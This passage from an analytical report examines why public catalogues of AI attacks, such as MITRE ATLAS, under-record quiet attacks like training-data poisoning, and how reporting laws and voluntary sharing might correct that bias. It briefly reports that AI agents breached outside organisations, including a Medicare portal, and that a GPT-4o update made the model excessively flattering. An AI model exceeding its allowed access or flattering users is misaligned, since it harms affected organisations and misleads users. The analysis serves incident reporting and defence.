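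Missing techniques are therefore mainly a problem for the list of causes. The bank can partly compensate with safeguards that can reduce harm whatever the cause, listed or not, such as limits on large transfers, delays before money leaves a new account, and manual checks of randomly chosen payments.

### What an analyst can write about completeness

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It usually depends on a hazard list, so a reviewer will want to know what the analyst did to make that list complete.

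Standards and laws in this area tend to require a reasonable search for hazards. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, requires manufacturers to identify known and foreseeable hazards. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and to evaluate other risks found through monitoring after the system goes on the market. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so following this approach might be voluntary for the bank.

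Exercises matter under a test of foreseeability because a company will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack that researchers had already published, even if no criminal has used it. However, an attack's absence from ATLAS does not make it unforeseeable, since an experienced fraud investigator may foresee attacks that have never appeared there.

Some common claims go further than the evidence allows:

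| Claim to avoid | Claim the analyst can defend |
|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete. | The list contains every applicable hazard that the named methods found. |
| The list covers all known attacks on AI. | The team checked every technique in a named version of ATLAS and recorded why it excluded any. |
| Nobody attacks models like this one. | ATLAS has no such case, but a victim would be unlikely to notice or report one. |
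| The team estimates that three hazards are missing. | The team estimates that at least three are missing, assuming that its two searches were independent. |

Suppose the bank's analyst finds the six hazards in the table, and a group of fraud investigators who have not seen them lists nine, including four of the same ones. Capture-recapture, which assumes the two lists are independent, gives an estimate of 6 × 9 / 4 = 13.5 hazards. The lists together contain 11, so two or three appear to be missing. The true number is probably higher, because the investigators and the contributors to ATLAS are likely to have overlooked the same hard-to-notice attacks. The calculation is still useful because it suggests that the combined list would be incomplete even if the two lists were independent.

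The statement in the safety case might read:

The team reviewed all 178 techniques and sub-techniques in the July 2026 edition of ATLAS. Fraud investigators separately examined each step from payment to retraining. The two searches found 11 hazards, four of which appeared in both. The team does not claim that the list is complete. It found little public evidence about internal payment models and thinks any missing causes are most likely to involve poisoned training data or dishonest employees. Payment limits and random checks offer protection even when the cause has not been identified.

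A reviewer can challenge each part of this statement, for example by asking whether the investigators had seen the ATLAS list beforehand or whether the random checks would detect a poisoned model. The team should also set a date for repeating the search. MITRE updates ATLAS monthly, and the bank may change its data sources or give the assistant new powers more often than it revises its safety case.

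## Would reporting duties and incident sharing correct the bias?

Reporting laws would correct only part of the bias, because they can make organisations disclose attacks they know about but can do little about attacks that nobody noticed or that the victim mistook for ordinary errors. The laws in place in October 2026 correct very little of it, since they cover few systems and don't require authorities to publish individual reports.

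### Who must report, and to whom

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act and two American state laws create duties to report AI incidents. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with a duty specific to AI.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | The national market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
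| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | The same broad categories | State authorities | 72 hours |

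A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and systems for certain sensitive uses, such as credit scoring. "Frontier models" and "models with systemic risk" both roughly mean the most capable general-purpose models, so the last three rows of the table concern only a few companies.

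Under the Act, a serious incident is one that leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider that blames its losses on ordinary error will conclude that it has nothing to report.

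Some summaries of the deadlines include a category that is not in Article 73. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, gives five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. That limit appears to come from the code of practice for general-purpose models.

None of the four laws requires a company to tell the public about incidents. California's emergency office must produce an anonymised annual summary from 2027. In the EU, national authorities must pass every serious incident on to the European Commission, which also runs the AI Office. The Commission will hold both sets of reports and could publish combined statistics, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or share the reports.

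The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the AI Office to publish its decision and name the companies involved when it finds that a system under its supervision broke the rules. This could create a new bias, because these public records would omit companies that suffered an attack despite following the rules.

### Gaps in the European duty

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July, just before the original deadline. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027. The Omnibus did not change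 the start date of Article 55, which has applied since August 2025.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin will remain exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus also moved machinery to separate rules, which must reflect Article 73 by August 2028.

Even after those dates, many of the attacks discussed so far would fall outside the duty:

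- **A bank's fraud model:** Because of the Act's exception for fraud detection, a bank would not have to report that somebody had poisoned one.
- **A public chatbot:** An embarrassing answer is unlikely to cause harm serious enough to count.
- **Identity checks:** The high-risk biometric uses are remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. A service that only confirms that people are who they claim to be is not among them, so a fraud like the one against ID.me would probably go unreported.
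- **A hospital model that ranks patients:** This would probably be high-risk. But if it is also a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and other injuries to patients come under medical device law.

Failed attacks also fall outside the duty because they cause no serious harm, so a law like this would not reduce the shortage of records in which a safeguard worked.

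### What a wider duty could do

Suppose a wider law covered both attacks in the earlier numerical example, and the authorities published every report. The example had 1,000 cases each of attack A, prompt injection against a public chatbot, and attack B, poisoning of a bank's fraud model. The table changes only one of the six filters, the chance of disclosure.

| Situation | Chance of disclosure, A | Chance of disclosure, B | Records of A | Records of B | Ratio |
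|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 0.5 | 0.05 | 145.8 | 0.675 | 216 to 1 |
| Duty covers both, and everyone complies | 1 | 1 | 291.6 | 13.5 | 21.6 to 1 |
| Duty covers both, but only half the banks comply | 1 | 0.5 | 291.6 | 6.75 | 43.2 to 1 |
| Duty covers only chatbots | 1 | 0.05 | 291.6 | 0.675 | 432 to 1 |
| Duty covers only fraud models | 0.5 | 1 | 145.8 | 13.5 | 10.8 to 1 |

Full compliance cuts the ratio from 216 to about 22 but no further, because the bank never has anything to report in 970 of the 1,000 poisonings.

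A narrow reporting duty can make the bias worse, for example if lawmakers start with the most visible AI products. A duty that covers only chatbots doubles the ratio to 432 to 1.

The wider duty would also make the absence of an entry more informative. If every bank complied and the attacks were independent, the chance that the catalogue contained none of the 1,000 poisonings would fall from 51% to about 1 in 800,000. An empty record would become surprising at about 221 poisonings, down from 4,440. But if the 1,000 poisonings belonged to 10 campaigns, and each campaign had only one chance of entering the catalogue, the chance of an empty record would still be 87%.

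Reducing the ratio further requires finding more of the quiet attacks. If audits doubled both the chance of detecting attack B and the chance of attributing it, the ratio under a full duty would fall from 21.6 to 5.4.

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate an incident after reporting it. During the investigation, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes without first telling the authorities. This restriction should preserve evidence that a company might otherwise overwrite, though only once somebody has noticed a problem.

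Even a well-equipped company can struggle to explain what its model did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each apparently beneficial, had combined to cause the problem, but it was not certain. No attacker was involved, and the effect was obvious to users. A bank looking for a few poisoned examples in its training data would have a harder task.

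### Voluntary sharing

Organisations can also share incidents voluntarily. MITRE says its AI Incident Sharing initiative covers accidents as well as attacks. In an interview for IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024), MITRE's Christina Liaghati said anonymising the reports lets organisations share them without fear for their reputation. She added that the form has few required fields, to make reporting easier.

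A short form should bring in more reports but may not provide enough detail for a case study. The date, the kind of system and the kind of attack would still be enough to measure reporting bias. MITRE does not appear to have published the number of submissions. If it released yearly totals for each kind of attack, analysts could compare them with ATLAS without learning who the victims were.

MITRE has also begun to investigate new threats more quickly. Cunningham and Dotter report that the Secure AI project helped produce the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report. This is probably the investigation of the AI assistant OpenClaw that MITRE (2026) released on 9 February. It covers four cases and came out 15 days after the earliest and six days after the latest. MITRE identified seven new techniques and listed possible safeguards, though some were still under investigation.

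Fast publication helps people who use OpenClaw, but researchers carried out all four attacks. One case came from HiddenLayer, a security company that had taken part in Secure AI in 2024. Publishing such cases faster adds to the part of the record that was already easiest to fill.

MITRE suggests that the most frequently observed techniques indicate the most likely vulnerabilities, and that a technique's maturity can be used to estimate its real-world likelihood. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes the recurring techniques as ones adversaries rely on. Four demonstrations by researchers are too little evidence for these claims.

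Readers could easily misinterpret a quick report. In the investigation, MITRE mentions more than 4,000 downloads of a poisoned add-on within an hour, a count the researcher reached by exploiting flaws in the site's interface. The ATLAS record lists 16 users who downloaded and ran the add-on in the first eight hours. Anyone who took the download count for the number of people affected would overstate that number by a factor of about 250.

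In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a playbook for companies and governments to voluntarily share information about AI security incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises that informed the playbook, in which participants talked through an imagined incident. The second tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were adding AI to their systems. Including those operators is useful because industrial victims are missing from ATLAS. But CISA does not appear to have published how many incidents it has received either.

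The playbook also has a narrow scope. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the playbook and the US standards institute NIST share a working definition in which the AI system is the victim or target. This definition excludes a criminal's use of AI to write a more convincing phishing email. It probably also excludes APT28's use of a language model to write commands for its malware, although ATLAS includes that case.

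Frontier AI companies can share information through their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes continuous sharing among companies, researchers and governments from formal reports to an authority. Members can exchange information about weaknesses such as data poisoning, but the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. Members may therefore learn about attacks that never appear in a public catalogue.

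### How long disclosure took in 2026

In 2026 the public learned that AI agents from three companies had breached outside organisations. These were not attacks on machine learning models, so the cases are relevant here only for their timing:

| Company | When the breaches happened | When the company disclosed or confirmed them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. |
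| Google | May | Google confirmed the case in September, after a press report. |
| OpenAI | June | OpenAI told the Australian government in September that an agent had accessed a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. |

Disclosure took roughly three to four months in each case. These companies have large security teams and detailed records of what their systems do, so a small firm might well take longer. Three cases are too few to give a reliable average, and the table cannot include undisclosed breaches.

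The dates also do not show when each company found out, and Article 73's 15-day deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident. The deadline would have made little difference if a company took three months to notice a breach, but if it knew within a week, the authorities could have learned of the breach months earlier under a duty that covered the case.

Delays like these make recent months look safer than they were. A search of public sources in early July would have found none of the three cases, although all had already begun. Researchers' demonstrations of attacks on OpenClaw, by contrast, reached MITRE's readers within about two weeks. The newest part of a catalogue therefore probably has an even higher ratio of exercises to incidents than the rest.

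### Objections to wider reporting

Confidentiality is a serious obstacle because the most useful evidence is often the most sensitive. Ezell and colleagues point out that voluntary databases usually lack material such as an agent's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. That text could help investigators understand why a prompt injection succeeded, but it may contain users' private information.

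Ezell and colleagues suggest separating what a company puts in a report from what it keeps for investigators who ask for it. The company would keep activity logs, system documentation and information on the tools an agent used. This would protect private data better than publishing everything, and would also improve the recording step, because companies would have to keep the evidence.

Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them in court. The Frontier Model Forum warns that voluntary sharing can accidentally trigger a formal reporting duty, which would give companies a reason to share less. The Forum represents companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in light rules, but the concern is plausible. The Forum also warns against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. Article 73 partly addresses this by allowing an incomplete first report, followed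 by a complete one.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose mandatory disclosure for severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database for the rest. They also want governments to clarify liability. Many of them work in insurance, and they suggest that insurers could require a structured technical investigation before settling a major claim and pool the results in a database.

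Insurance would give victims a reason to investigate, which a reporting duty alone does not. A bank that wanted compensation for poisoned training data would have to look for evidence of the poisoning. Claims data would still leave out uninsured organisations, and the public would benefit only if insurers released some of it.

Published details can also help attackers. This risk is much greater for case studies than for statistics, since a criminal who knows that 14 banks reported poisoned models still does not know how to poison one. MITRE could delay publishing a case study until the supplier has fixed the flaw. But some flaws take a long time to fix, and meanwhile other users of the product would not know they were exposed.

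Better reporting can also be mistaken for a rise in attacks. In the numerical example, a full reporting duty increases the records of attack B 20-fold, from 0.675 to 13.5, with no change in the number of attacks. Even if attacks halved that year, the records would rise tenfold.

Mengesha and colleagues note that raw counts combine how readily people report incidents, how widely people use AI, and how often that use causes harm. They prefer to compare trends, because a constant bias cancels out. If the recording probability stays at q while the number of attacks goes from N₁ to N₂, the ratio of records is N₂q / N₁q = N₂ / N₁, the true ratio. A new reporting duty changes q, so comparing records from before and after it began no longer gives the true ratio. Authorities could reduce this problem by publishing the date of each attack as well as the date of the report, and analysts could compare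 only years after the duty began.

### What aviation's experience suggests

Aviation is the usual model for confidential reporting. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States report safety problems, including their own mistakes. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within 10 days, but not for accidents or crimes. Trout and colleagues propose that NIST run a similar database for AI.

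The aviation reporting system addresses two of the obstacles to disclosure, because people can report without their employer's permission and gain some protection by doing so. With a similar system, a bank investigator who suspected that somebody had tampered with the fraud model could report it even if the bank wanted to keep it quiet. But most aviation reports describe honest mistakes, and someone who poisons a model on purpose has no reason to report it.

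Half a century of incident reporting has not removed the bias in aviation. Airline pilots submit most of the reports, and a pilot who thinks a controller noticed an error has more reason to file than one who thinks nobody saw it. NASA warns that people's willingness to report affects the data, and that the number of reports on a problem cannot show how common it is.

Aviation can compensate for this because it has other evidence. Authorities know roughly how many flights take place, so they can calculate accident rates, and investigators examine serious accidents whether or not anybody volunteers a report. MITRE operates a second aviation database, which it cites as a precedent for sharing AI incidents. That database combines voluntary reports with data recorded during flights, so analysts can find a dangerous landing approach that no pilot reported.

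AI has no equivalent on that scale. The closest equivalent would be for banks or hospitals to pool logs from their models, along with the number of decisions each model made and the results of random audits. Analysts could then search for attacks that no victim had recognised and estimate how often such attacks happen.
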